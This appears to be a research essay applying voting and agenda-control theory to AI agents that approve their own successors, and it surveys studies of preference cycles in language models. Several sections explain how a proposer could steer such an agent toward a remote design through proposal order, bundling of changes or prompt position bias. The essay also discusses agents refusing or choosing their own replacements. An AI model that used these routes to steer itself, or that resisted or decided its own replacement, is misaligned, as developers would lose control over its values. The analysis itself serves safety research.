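Increasing differences also prevents cycles in a single agent that accepts one candidate at a time and doesn't look ahead. Suppose the designs lie on a line from cautious to bold, each has coherent preferences, and bolder designs gain at least as much from extra boldness as cautious ones do. Any cycle would have a most cautious member, m. Let p be the design before m and y the design after it. Since m prefers the bolder y to itself, p, which is bolder than m, must also prefer y to m. But p also prefers m to itself, so it prefers y to itself and could have skipped m. Repeating this argument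 removes designs until only two remain, each preferring the other, which the same assumption rules out. The agent can overshoot and reverse direction, but it never returns to a design it has left.

For example, suppose five designs are numbered from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). Designs 1 and 2 like 1 best, 3 likes itself best, and 4 and 5 like 5 best. Each prefers designs closer to its favourite. An agent that starts as 2 can only become 1, and one that starts as 4 can only become 5. The starting design determines where the agent ends, regardless of the order of proposals.

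This protection disappears if the designs do not lie on one line, or if being bold makes a successor want less boldness. It also assumes that each successor's preferences are coherent, which is not true of the agent that starts with a cycle.

### When a better state leads to a worse one

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built on Roberts's results in "Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs" (2012). They allow any finite set of political arrangements, each with its own payoffs and its own list of groups powerful enough to change it. If people are patient enough and there are no cycles of a certain kind, an arrangement is stable exactly when no such group prefers another *stable* arrangement. The arrangement a society settles on depends on the one it starts with.

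In their example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. It would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but the middle class would then have enough power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least. A patient elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy, even though both groups would be better off under a constitutional one. An agent could refuse an improved successor for the same reason. Suppose agent a prefers b to itself and itself to c, but b would choose c as its successor, and c would then keep itself. If a is far-sighted, it rejects b and stays as it is. If it judges only the next candidate, it becomes b and then c.

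The elite still has to live under democracy after it loses power, but a replaced agent may no longer exist. The agent therefore has the same reason for caution only if it cares about what happens after it is gone. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does care, because it uses its present utility function to evaluate the whole future.

The assumption about cycles is a more serious obstacle. Acemoglu and his co-authors exclude cases in which those with power in each arrangement prefer the next one, all the way round to the first. Without this assumption, their test for stability can fail to give an answer. Suppose a prefers only b to itself, b prefers only c, and c prefers only a. If a is stable, c is unstable, because it would move to a. That makes b stable, because the only design it prefers is unstable. But then a would move to b, which contradicts the assumption that a is stable.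 If a is unstable, b must be stable, so c must be unstable, which is possible only if a is stable. A similar cycle of four designs has two consistent answers, in which either the first and third designs are stable or the second and fourth are. An agent in a cycle therefore can't determine where to stop by looking ahead alone.

The club model also gives no one control over the agenda. In Roberts's equilibrium, the club chooses a size that no other size would defeat in a majority vote of the current members, so they have in effect considered every alternative. An agent that sees one candidate at a time has not done this, and whoever picks the candidate has an influence that the model leaves out.

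## Does it matter who or what proposes the successors?

In the 1970s, Charles Plott, who had worked out when a policy can be undefeated, belonged to a flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. He and another member, the lawyer Michael Levine, helped draw up the agenda. They arranged the questions so that the votes would lead to the fleet they preferred, and the club chose it.

One meeting could not show whether the agenda had changed the outcome, so Plott and Levine tested this in the laboratory. Groups chose from a short list of options by majority vote, and each member's payment depended on which option won. The experimenters designed different agendas to lead to different options, and the groups mostly chose as predicted.

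Plott and Levine's agendas split the options into two sets. The group voted on which set to keep, then that set was split again, and so on until one option remained. They considered three ways a member might choose between sets: picking the one with their favourite option, avoiding the one with their least favourite, or picking the one with the higher average value. The table applies the first rule to Condorcet's three voters, who rank the options c b a, b a c and a c b.

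| First vote | Set that wins | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, or c | a and b (voters 2 and 3) | a or b | b |
| b and c, or a | b and c (voters 1 and 2) | b or c | c |
| a and c, or b | a and c (voters 1 and 3) | a or c | a |

How the options are grouped decides the result. Even a Condorcet winner can lose when it is compared with a set of options instead of a single one, as happens under the successive procedure. Pairwise approval avoids this problem, but the problem returns if a developer first asks an agent whether its next version should be one of the fast designs or one of the careful ones.

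### Which features change together

A proposer can also influence an agent by deciding how many features each candidate changes. Marengo and Settepanella (2012), in *Social choice among complex objects*, consider friends planning an evening. They can go to a restaurant or a film, at 8 or 10 o'clock, by car or on foot, so there are eight possible plans. The friends revise one bundle of features at a time and leave the rest unchanged.

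In one example, a group of friends is choosing an activity, a means of travel and a time. A majority prefers walking to dinner at 8 over every other plan except walking to a film at 10. If a single proposal can change both the activity and the time, the friends may never settle. They leave dinner at 8 for the film at 10, the film for dinner at 10, and then dinner at 10 for dinner at 8. If a proposal can instead change the activity and the means of travel together, but the time only separately, they end up walking to dinner at 8, whatever plan they start with. The friends' preferences are the same in both cases, but under the second arrangement no single proposal can replace dinner at 8 with the film at 10.

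Bundling can also determine which stable plan a group reaches. In another example, each design has three features that can be 0 or 1. Design 000 loses only to 011, which loses only to 101. Moving from 000 to 011 requires changing the second and third features together, and moving from 011 to 101 requires changing the first and second together.

| Features that may change together | Where the process ends |
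|---|---|
| First and second | 000 |
| Second and third | 011 |
| None | 000 or 011, depending on the start |

Marengo and Settepanella prove that a design is a stopping point under some choice of bundles if and only if every design that beats it differs from it in at least two features. They also find that large bundles generally tend to produce more cycles, while small ones tend to produce more stopping points, which gives more influence to whoever chooses the bundles and the starting design. Shepsle attributes the stability of committees to a rule that members may change only one issue at a time, which is a case of very small bundles.

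### Would an agent that looks ahead refuse the first step?

An agent that could see where the path led might refuse to start, like the elite that keeps its absolute monarchy. Our agent with the criteria c d a b, a b c d and b c d a went from c to b, then to a, and then to d. If it had known that b would lead to d, it could apparently have stayed as c.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that foresight often doesn't protect voters from the proposer. In its model, one proposer has a fixed number of rounds and chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Voters look ahead and care only about the final policy. Neither the proposer nor the voters can commit to what they will do later.

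Their main example uses the same three rankings as our agent, with different letters. Suppose the proposer likes d best, then a, then b, then c. With one proposal left, she offers her favorite of the designs the agent will accept. An agent with design c therefore becomes b, b becomes a, a becomes d, and d stays as it is. We work backwards from these results to fill in the table.

| Proposals left | Ends as, if now a | If now b | If now c | If now d |
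|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | a | b | d |
| 2 | d | d | a | d |
| 3 | d | d | d | d |

Suppose the agent is c, with three proposals left, and the proposer offers b. If the agent accepts, it will be b with two proposals left, and will end as d. If it refuses, it will still be c with two proposals left, and will end as a. Two of its three criteria rank d above a, so it accepts b. The next two decisions, whether to become a and then whether to become d, are also choices between ending as d and ending as a, and the same two criteria favour d each time.

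The agent would rather stay as c than end as d, but refusing b doesn't keep it at c, because b beats c and the agent knows it would accept b later. It could be sure of avoiding d only if it could bind itself to refuse every later offer, for instance by becoming a coherent version of c like those in the lock-in example.

Ali and colleagues call a choice problem *manipulable* if, for every policy except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority of voters strictly prefer. Their Theorem 1 covers a finite set of policies with no ties. If the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one, the proposer gets her favourite in every equilibrium, from every starting policy, if and only if the problem is manipulable.

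The proof extends the reasoning in the table. With one round left, the proposer gets her favourite improvement on the present policy. With two rounds left, she can get her favourite improvement on the one-round result, because a majority prefers it to what would happen if they refused. Each extra round moves the final result up her ranking until she can't improve it further. In a manipulable problem, she reaches that point only at her favourite policy.

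Foresight does protect the agent in some problems that are not manipulable. Suppose we change three comparisons in the example so that a beats c and d, and d beats b. A short-sighted agent that starts as c will still accept b and then d. A foresighted agent knows that if it is still c in the last round, the proposer will offer a, the best she can then get. It prefers a to d, so it refuses any proposal that would lead to d and ends as a, however many rounds there are. The proposer could still get d if she were able to commit to offering d first and b second, because refusing d would then leave the agent as b.

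Manipulability is common when policies vary in several respects. Ali and colleagues prove that, with Euclidean preferences and an odd number of voters, almost all arrangements of ideal points in three or more dimensions are manipulable. From any policy other than the proposer's ideal point, some small sideways move will generally win a majority. Such a move barely changes the proposer's distance from her ideal, so tilting it slightly toward her ideal brings her closer without losing the majority. With infinitely many policies and enough rounds, she can get as close to her ideal as she likes, provided that voters who are indifferent between two final outcomes always break the tie in the same way.

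In two dimensions, this argument can fail on a line through the proposer's ideal point that divides the voters evenly, and it always fails somewhere if her ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the proposer can lead a foresighted agent from anywhere in our triangle example to (10, 0). She could try adding a third feature to the designs. According to Ali and colleagues, this can help her even if that feature is already exactly as she wants it, because it gives her something to trade.

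Adding something divisible that every voter wants, such as money, makes any problem manipulable, and three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. An agent whose criteria each benefit from more processor time might be manipulable in the same way if proposals can redistribute that time freely.

The deadline matters too. Ali and colleagues compare their result with models that have no last round. In one of these, the process ends only when voters reject a proposal or the proposer offers the policy they already have. An agent that is b then refuses a, because it would later move from a to d, which it likes less than b. An agent that starts as c accepts b and stops there. Another model, in which proposals never end and voters are very patient, gives the same outcomes for finite lists without ties. The proposer gets d only because everyone knows when she will make her last offer. A developer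 who will freeze a design on a known date has a similar advantage, but would lose it if the agent could keep replacing itself indefinitely.

### When everyone can make proposals

The proposer in this model also has no competitors. *Equilibrium agenda formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2004), by contrast, models committees in which any member can add to the agenda and members anticipate how others will extend it. In that paper's model, an agenda can be final only if no member would prefer the result of adding to it.

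They apply this to the amendment procedure, with the existing policy entering the last vote and members voting strategically. The possible outcomes are then the results of voting on *complete* agendas, which include every alternative. These outcomes form the Banks set, named after the political scientist Jeffrey Banks, which can be much smaller than the top cycle.

For example, suppose three legislators each want a project for their own district, and the districts share all costs equally. The projects have different costs, and every legislator prefers building all three to building none. All eight possible combinations of projects, from none to all three, are in the top cycle, so short-sighted voters could end up with any of them. If the legislators start with no projects, the only equilibrium outcome is to build the two cheapest. If they start with only the cheapest project, the outcome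 is to build the other two instead, which is the worst result for the legislator who was best off at the start.

Suppose each of our agent's three criteria is represented by a voter who can also propose designs. If the agent starts as c, the last vote is between c and the survivor of the earlier votes. Only b beats c, so an earlier vote for a or d is in effect a vote for c. Two of the three voters prefer b to c, and together they can propose b and keep it in until the last vote. The agent therefore ends as b, whereas a sole proposer could obtain d.

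More generally, Dutta and colleagues prove that if the voting rule never picks an alternative that another one on the agenda Pareto-dominates, equilibrium agendas never lead to a Pareto-dominated outcome. This rules out d. But the result does not cover short-sighted voting. In one example, members propose strategically but vote sincerely, and an equilibrium agenda leads to an outcome that all three members rank below another available one. Competition between proposers helps less if the agent judging their proposals doesn't look ahead.

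### How far one replacement can go

If designs differ by distance, even a sole proposer facing a short-sighted agent has limits, which depend on the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Feld and colleagues show that a single vote can increase a policy's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. A short proof also shows why outward movement is so slow when the steps are small.

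Let the present policy be at distance d from the yolk's centre, a proposal be at distance D, and the two policies be m apart. Voters divide along the perpendicular bisector between the policies, so the proposal can win only if the median line parallel to the bisector lies on the proposal's side. Every median line passes within the yolk's radius r of the centre, so if the proposal wins, the centre can lie at most r from the bisector on the present policy's side.

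If the centre lies a distance s on that side, Pythagoras' theorem gives D² − d² = 2sm. Since s is at most r,

D² − d² ≤ 2rm.

The distance between the two policies is at most the sum of their distances from the centre, so m ≤ D + d. Dividing both sides by D + d gives D − d ≤ 2r.

For an equilateral triangle of ideal points, the yolk is the circle that fits inside it, with a radius of about 0.29 side lengths. Each vote can therefore move the policy outwards by at most 0.58 side lengths. On the mirror-image path, each vote before the last moved it outwards by about 0.50 on average. The path reached (10, 0) in nineteen votes, and by this bound no path from the same starting point could have reached it in fewer than fifteen.

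Getting there also took very large jumps. If each change may be at most one side length, the first inequality implies that the same journey takes at least 154 votes, and if each may be at most a tenth of a side length, at least 1,538. Feld and colleagues give a similar example with a yolk of radius 1 and changes of at most 6. This limit makes no difference at distance 2 from the centre, but at distance 30 it reduces the greatest possible outward movement by 90%. They suspect that in two dimensions such a limit eventually stops outward movement, though they did not prove it and do not expect it in higher dimensions.

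Moving inwards takes far fewer votes. One vote can move the committee from any policy more than 2r from the yolk's centre to the centre itself, and two votes can move it from any policy to any other that is closer to the centre. After a proposer has used nineteen votes to lead an agent to (10, 0), a rival can bring it back with one proposal.

These limits matter more when the yolk is small compared with the spread of ideal points. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most committees, and probably to shrink as members join. An agent with three sharply conflicting criteria has a large yolk, like the triangle. With dozens of criteria spread fairly evenly around a common middle, the yolk could be a hundredth as wide as the spread of ideal points, and moving outwards by that full spread would take at least a hundred replacements.

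### Do cycles matter in practice?

In 1967, before McKelvey's theorem, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that cycles in majority voting hardly matter. He imagined many voters spread evenly over a rectangle of possible policies. Every line that divides the voters equally then passes close to the middle, so a policy closer to the middle almost always beats one farther away. Voting should therefore move quickly inwards until only small differences remain. Cycles could still occur near the middle, but few people would care about them or bother to propose such minor changes.

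McKelvey's theorem shows that Tullock was wrong to confine cycles to the middle of the policy space. But the limits on outward movement support much of his practical argument, because a large, balanced electorate is unlikely to follow a long path to a remote policy by accident.

The *uncovered set* makes the idea of a middle more precise. It consists of the designs that no other design covers. If there are no ties, these are the designs that an agent can reach from any other in at most two replacements.

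For our four-design agent, the uncovered set is a, b and c. It excludes d because c covers d: c beats both d and a, the only design that d beats. The top cycle includes d, although d is the one design that another beats on every criterion.

In the spatial model, the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre, because the centre covers everything farther out. For the triangle, this distance is about 1.15 side lengths. According to Feld and colleagues, McKelvey showed in 1986 that several kinds of competition lead to outcomes in this set. They conclude that his earlier theorem matters most when one person controls the agenda. Such a person can still lead a short-sighted agent outside the uncovered set, as the replacement of c by d shows.

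### Proposals without an aim

Many processes generate proposals that are not chosen to steer the agent. John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel (1984) studied a committee that replaces its present policy with one drawn at random from those that beat it. They proved that, with Euclidean preferences and majority rule, the probability distribution over policies converges to a stable one. They also showed that this distribution is concentrated around the middle, and that the bound on its spread is tighter when the yolk is smaller. Remote policies may still be reachable, but they are improbable.

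The triangle example shows the pull towards the middle. When the present policy is 10 side lengths from the centre, the policies that beat it form an area close to a circle of radius 10 around the centre. If every point in this area is equally likely to be the next policy, the next policy will be about 6.7 side lengths from the centre on average. Only about 2% of the area is farther from the centre than the present policy.

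Policies far from the centre are also much easier to replace. Suppose proposals come at random from a square 100 side lengths wide, centred on the triangle. About one in 32 would beat a policy 10 side lengths from the centre, but only about one in 55,000 would beat the centre itself. The agent therefore spends most of its time near the centre, even though every policy can be replaced.

The same contrast appears in the four-design example, which has no distances. If each of the other three designs is equally likely to be proposed at every step, the agent spends 40% of its time as b in the long run, 30% as c, 20% as a and 10% as d, whereas a proposer who wants d can get it every time. But random proposals do not always favour one design. In the three-design cycle, the agent spends a third of its time as each design, because the cycle has no middle.

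Experiments with real committees also found that choices tended towards the centre. Morris Fiorina and Plott (1978) had committees of five choose a point on a two-dimensional grid by majority vote. Each member had an ideal point and earned less the farther the committee's choice was from it. Members proposed changes themselves and could vote to stop. When an undefeated point existed and the payments were large enough to matter, the committees tended to choose points near it. When no undefeated point existed, the choices still clustered instead of scattering across the grid.

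Plott therefore helped to show that someone can steer a group by planning its agenda, and that a group without a planned agenda can behave quite predictably. The findings are compatible because nobody in the second experiment had sole control over the proposals. The committees were also small and stopped after a limited number of votes, so we can infer little from the results about what a patient proposer could do over hundreds of rounds.

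### Who might propose successors to an AI system?

An adversary comes closest to McKelvey's proposer. An adversary who knows how an agent compares designs, and can make many proposals without competition, can aim for a remote design. How far the adversary can move the agent depends on how many replacements the agent will accept, how much each may change, and how evenly the agent's criteria balance around a common middle. Limiting the number of replacements or the size of each change makes remote designs harder to reach. Letting someone else make proposals also helps, because one proposal near the middle can undo a long series of steps away from it.

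Developers could fit either of two models. A team with one aim and a fixed release date resembles the proposer in Ali and colleagues' model, at least if the agent's approval decides what the team can release. Teams with different aims that can each propose candidates are more like the committee in Dutta and colleagues' model. Developers also tend to combine many changes in one release, so Marengo and Settepanella's results apply too. An agent might accept a package that includes a change it would have refused if proposed separately, or accept two changes separately but refuse them together.

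Pairwise approval describes a training process less naturally. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score on some objective, without the model approving each adjustment. Pairwise approval becomes relevant if the system's own judgements determine which changes survive, for example when a model grades the answers it will learn from. These changes are usually small and numerous, so the inequality for small steps is the most useful guide. It offers limited reassurance, because training can involve a huge number of steps in a space with far more than two dimensions, and the objective can push in the same direction throughout, unlike random proposals.

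The random model is a reasonable first approximation for an agent that looks for its own improvements by trying out variations, especially if the search has no built-in preference for certain kinds of design. An agent that searches only near its present design would move more slowly than in Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel's model, but would still tend to move inwards from a distant starting point. An agent that generated a large batch of candidates and compared them all before choosing would no longer be using pairwise approval, and its method for resolving cycles would matter more than the order in which the candidates appeared.

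The limits based on the yolk and the results about the uncovered set and random proposals all assume that the same voters, with the same preferences, judge every proposal. Ali and colleagues make the same assumption, as do Dutta and colleagues. If replacement changes the agent's criteria, the middle can move too.

Suppose an agent starts at the centre of the triangle, and each replacement moves all three ideal points exactly as far as the design, in the same direction. The agent then stays at the centre of its triangle and faces the same choice after every replacement. It will accept a design just under 0.58 side lengths away across any side of the triangle, so a proposer can move it 10 side lengths in one direction in 18 replacements. With a fixed judge, whose ideal points don't move, getting that far from the centre in steps of the same size would take at least 300 replacements, if it were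 possible at all.

One proposal could return the agent to the original centre if the judge were fixed, but with the changing judge, all three criteria now reject that design, which has become remote. Even when proposals are random, the agent wanders away from its starting point, and its typical distance from there grows with the square root of the number of replacements.

Changing criteria can also stop a proposer early if a design on the planned route turns out to be a self-approving successor. To plan a route when criteria change, the proposer must know how each successor would judge the next candidate, not just the original agent's criteria.

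## What has been observed in actual AI systems?

The agents so far have been hypothetical, but researchers can ask a real language model to choose between almost any two things and check whether its answers form cycles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models using 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked each model which of two states it would prefer, presented pairs in both orders, and recorded how often each description won. They then checked random sets of three for cycles. The share of sets that formed cycles fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% for the largest, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each preference.

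This is good evidence that large models' preferences have a lot of structure, but a low rate of cycles doesn't guarantee a single endpoint. Suppose a model's preferences followed a perfect ranking of all 500 states, except that it preferred the last to the first. Every state would then be reachable from every other, as in the earlier ranking of 100 designs, but only 498 of the 20.7 million triples, about 0.002%, would be cycles. Conversely, if one state beat all the others, nearly 25% of triples could be cycles without affecting the endpoint.

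Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each state an average value with some random variation around it. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that such models assume each item has a one-dimensional score. The fitted values therefore always form a ranking, even if the underlying choices contain cycles.

### Models as graders

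Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models in this role. For each instruction in a standard test set, the judge compared the answers of three models in pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on about 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and the rate was highest when the three were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions, not far from the rate that coin tosses would produce.

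Much of this came from *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, swapping the two answers changed the preference in at least one comparison for over 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where position affected none of the three verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more cycles. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to make graders more consistent, describes the gains from changing the prompt as limited.

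When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both positions, they no longer found any cycles of three among the 20 models. If a developer adopted the winner of each averaged comparison, the order of the candidates would therefore not affect the final choice, except in near-ties. But the strengths of the preferences were still inconsistent. When Xu and colleagues ranked the models by win rate against a single opponent, using each of the 20 in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking.

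### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question whether coherence improves with scale. They took statements from the set used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After discarding unclear cases, they had 100 series of seven. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so a statement's win rate should never fall as its versions improve.

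Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences contained no fall. Yet when the models directly compared two versions of the same statement, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time.

A self-replacing agent with cyclic preferences could end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose it prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. If it starts as A+, a proposer can offer B and then A. The agent would approve both replacements and end as A, a weaker version of what it was.

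The other 40.5% of sequences are not all cycles of this kind, because a fall from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, while a cycle requires the improved version to lose to a statement that the weaker version beats. The measure can also be too lenient, because a model that always picks the fixed statement passes without responding to the improvements.

Scale made no consistent difference. The table gives the percentage of sequences without a fall for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

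| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped at every size, but it doesn't help every model. In GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, the figure fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

### Ranking moral wrongs

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of comparisons per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling could not create a cycle.

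In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted all 21 majority choices. Coin tosses would fit a ranking in only about one set in 416. But the models seldom followed a ranking reliably, and every choice matched it with at least 90% probability in only eight sets.

The rankings also depended on the order in which the two acts were listed. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, xAI's Grok went from treating physical harm as the worst violation to treating it as the second least serious. This gives the proposer another way to influence a self-replacing agent. If the agent favours whichever design comes first in the prompt, the proposer can get it to approve a move from x to y by listing y first, and later to approve the move back by listing x first.

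Averaging hid most of these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and presentation order, the choices of four of the five models fit a single ranking. For three of those four, this ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both presentation orders, so their low cycle rate describes a model's average preferences better than it describes any single decision.

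Llama 4, from Meta, was the exception, as its averaged choices violated transitivity in at least eleven of the 35 triples of principles. Coin tosses would produce about nine cycles. Four of the violating triples include respect for authority, and together these four cover all seven principles. If there are no exact ties, each of the four is a cycle, so every principle can be reached from every other through a series of pairwise choices. The top cycle then contains all seven principles, as in McKelvey's theorem, though these were judgements about wrongdoing and not about successors. None of the five models reasoned before answering, so the results may not hold for models that do.

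### Cycles and random inconsistency

Cycles that come from random answers may not recur, as in Rose's survey of crimes. A proposer can therefore plan around them only if the odds of each answer are stable.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether random variation around one ranking could explain the inconsistencies. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. The test was stricter than a search for cycles. If x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, x should beat z at least 90% of the time. A result of 70% fails the test, even though x still beats z more often than not. For nearly all combinations of model and task, the failures were too large for a single noisy ranking to explain, and they persisted when the prompt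 and presentation order stayed the same.

Some failures were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model contains several consistent orderings, like voters in a committee. A mixture of up to five orderings often predicted held-out choices better than one, especially for half-lives and moral dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues found less support for this idea, since a mixture of rankings exactly fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. The two results are compatible because it is fairly easy to predict better than a single noisy ranking, whereas the exact test can fail by a small margin. For instance, no mixture gives probabilities of 99% for x over y, 99% for y over z and 97% for x over z. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge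 that correlated noise could look like several orderings.

If they are right, a single answer is more like the decision of one randomly chosen committee member than a majority vote, which would make an agent easier to lead. Suppose the criteria are again c d a b, a b c d and b c d a, and one of them, chosen at random, decides each comparison. An agent that starts as c accepts a one time in three, and an agent that has become a accepts d two times in three. A proposer who can repeat offers will therefore eventually move the agent from c to d in two replacements, although all three criteria rank c above d.

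Inconsistent choices can come from confusion about facts as well as from conflicting values. For example, one of DeepSeek's models placed Denver third by population in two of its inferred orderings and 41st in the main one. About 14% of triples involving Denver failed the strict test, compared with 6% across the data set. Better information could remove this inconsistency without changing what the model values.

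*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" in another sense, to mean the share of a model's errors that comes from variation between attempts at the same task. This share doesn't show whether a model's preferences form cycles, because it is zero for a model that gives the same cyclic answers every time and can be high for one that answers at random and has no stable cycle. Replies to this line of research point out that the word also covers other properties, such as how well an agent's parts work together, but these don't show whether preferences form cycles either.

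### Does preference instability grow with capability?

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) found fewer cycles in their more capable model, which is consistent with Mazeika and colleagues. The paper seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues because it associates greater scale and capability with more "preference instability".

In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were asked which of two cards would be more useful at a given point in the card game Dominion. The comparisons covered 50 random sets of six cards, and the cycles in each model's preferences were counted. Each model was then shown one of its own cycles and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, and it always chose to remove them. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

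Lucassen and colleagues use "preference instability" to mean that a model would change its high-level preferences if it examined them. They worry that a capable agent might reconsider the goals its developers gave it the way it reconsiders a failing plan. Willingness to repair a cycle among cards is weak evidence for that, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

| Study | What counted as a failure | In larger or more capable models |
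|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | A cycle among three states of the world | Fewer failures |
| Xu and colleagues | Non-transitive verdicts on three answers | Fewer failures |
| Lucassen and colleagues | A cycle among cards | Fewer failures |
| Lucassen and colleagues | Choosing to revise cyclic preferences | More revision |
| Ajayi and colleagues | A lower win rate for an improved option | No consistent trend |

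The measurements therefore don't contradict each other. More capable models have usually had fewer cycles in direct comparisons, but they can still respond inconsistently when one option improves.

The card experiment comes closest to asking a model about its own redesign. However, the model never became the revised version and was asked only whether to remove the cycle. As in Armstrong's "unlosing" agent, a three-member cycle can be replaced by different rankings, so a model's willingness to remove the cycle doesn't determine which ranking it ends up with.

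### Systems that must beat their predecessors

Game-playing programs provide the clearest cases of a new version replacing the current one after beating it in a test. In DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), a new version of the network began generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far. This test is pairwise approval with a margin. The rules of Go determined the winner, so the criterion stayed the same for every version and did not depend on the program's own preferences about its successor.

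Cycles can occur even with a fixed judge. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors form a cycle, so each new version can beat its predecessor without any lasting progress.

Xu and colleagues summarise two studies of this problem. David Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) separated the part of a game that a ranking can describe from the part that is cyclic. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) compared real games to a spinning top, because cycles are most common among middling strategies and rarer among very weak and very strong ones. Cycles in the middle do little lasting harm if training eventually finds a strategy above them, just as cycles outside the top cycle don't affect the final design. But training can get stuck in these middle cycles if each version only has to beat the last. The developers of the StarCraft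 and Dota 2 systems trained them against a varied population of opponents.

Self-modifying coding agents are closer to an AI system that redesigns itself. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own program while its language model stayed the same. They tested each new version on a fixed set of programming tasks and kept the working versions in an archive. Any archived version could produce further versions. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

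Versions here are compared by a fixed test score, which ranks them and so cannot produce a cycle, apart from measurement error. The proposer does change, because each version writes the next set of modifications. The result still depends on the route taken. The line of descent to the best agent included versions that scored lower than their parents, which pairwise approval would have rejected. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and built only on the latest version, the agent improved much less.

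The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) chooses which agent to develop further based on how well each agent's descendants score. This is a form of looking ahead, but the scores still come from a fixed set of tasks.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described AI systems as doing research under human supervision or direction. A model may write the code for its successor or grade the successor's answers, but neither task means that the model's approval decides whether the successor replaces it.

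### How to test for order dependence

Each of these cases contains only part of the theoretical process. Language models can have cyclic preferences, but in the preference experiments the model's choices did not lead to its replacement. Game-playing programs and coding agents do replace their earlier versions, but results in a game or on a test decide the replacement. None of these studies gave a model a series of candidate successors, let its choices decide what it became, and varied the order of the candidates.

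An experiment could test for agenda dependence with existing methods. Researchers would train seven versions of one model to have different values but similar abilities. The original model would compare all 21 pairs, to represent a judge that stays fixed. Each version would also compare itself with the other six, to represent a judge that changes with each replacement. The researchers would repeat every comparison many times in both presentation orders. Before any replacement takes place, they could use the answers to work out which final successors are reachable.

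The researchers would then start with one version and offer the other six in each of the 720 orders. In the fixed-judge runs, the original model would make every decision. In the changing-judge runs, they would have each approved version judge the next candidate. Repeating every order ten times would take 43,200 decisions for each type of judge, about a tenth of the queries in Ajayi and colleagues' main design.

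The repetitions are needed because a model that answers at random would also reach different endpoints. Order matters only if the endpoints differ more between orders than between repetitions of the same order. A judge that follows a fixed numerical score without ties can serve as a check on the procedure, since it should reach the same endpoint every time.

Further runs could test deliberate steering. A proposer who has seen the comparisons would choose a target and plan a route to it, and the researchers would check whether this reaches the target more often than random orders do. They could also tell the model the later proposals in advance, to see whether it refuses an attractive first step. Since a model might answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one, in some runs the researchers should tell it truthfully that the version it approves will take over the rest of a task.

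## If many endpoints are reachable, does the agent have determinate final goals?

Such an experiment could show that an agent's endpoint depends on the order of proposals, but it would not tell us whether the agent has determinate final goals. Someone who says that an agent's goals are not settled could be making any of three claims:

- *Present indeterminacy*: the facts about the agent do not settle what it values for its own sake now.
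- *Open endpoint*: the agent's present goals do not settle which goals it will end with.
- *Unpredictability*: an observer cannot work out which goals it will end with.

We assume from here on that the designs differ in their final goals, and not just in speed or size.

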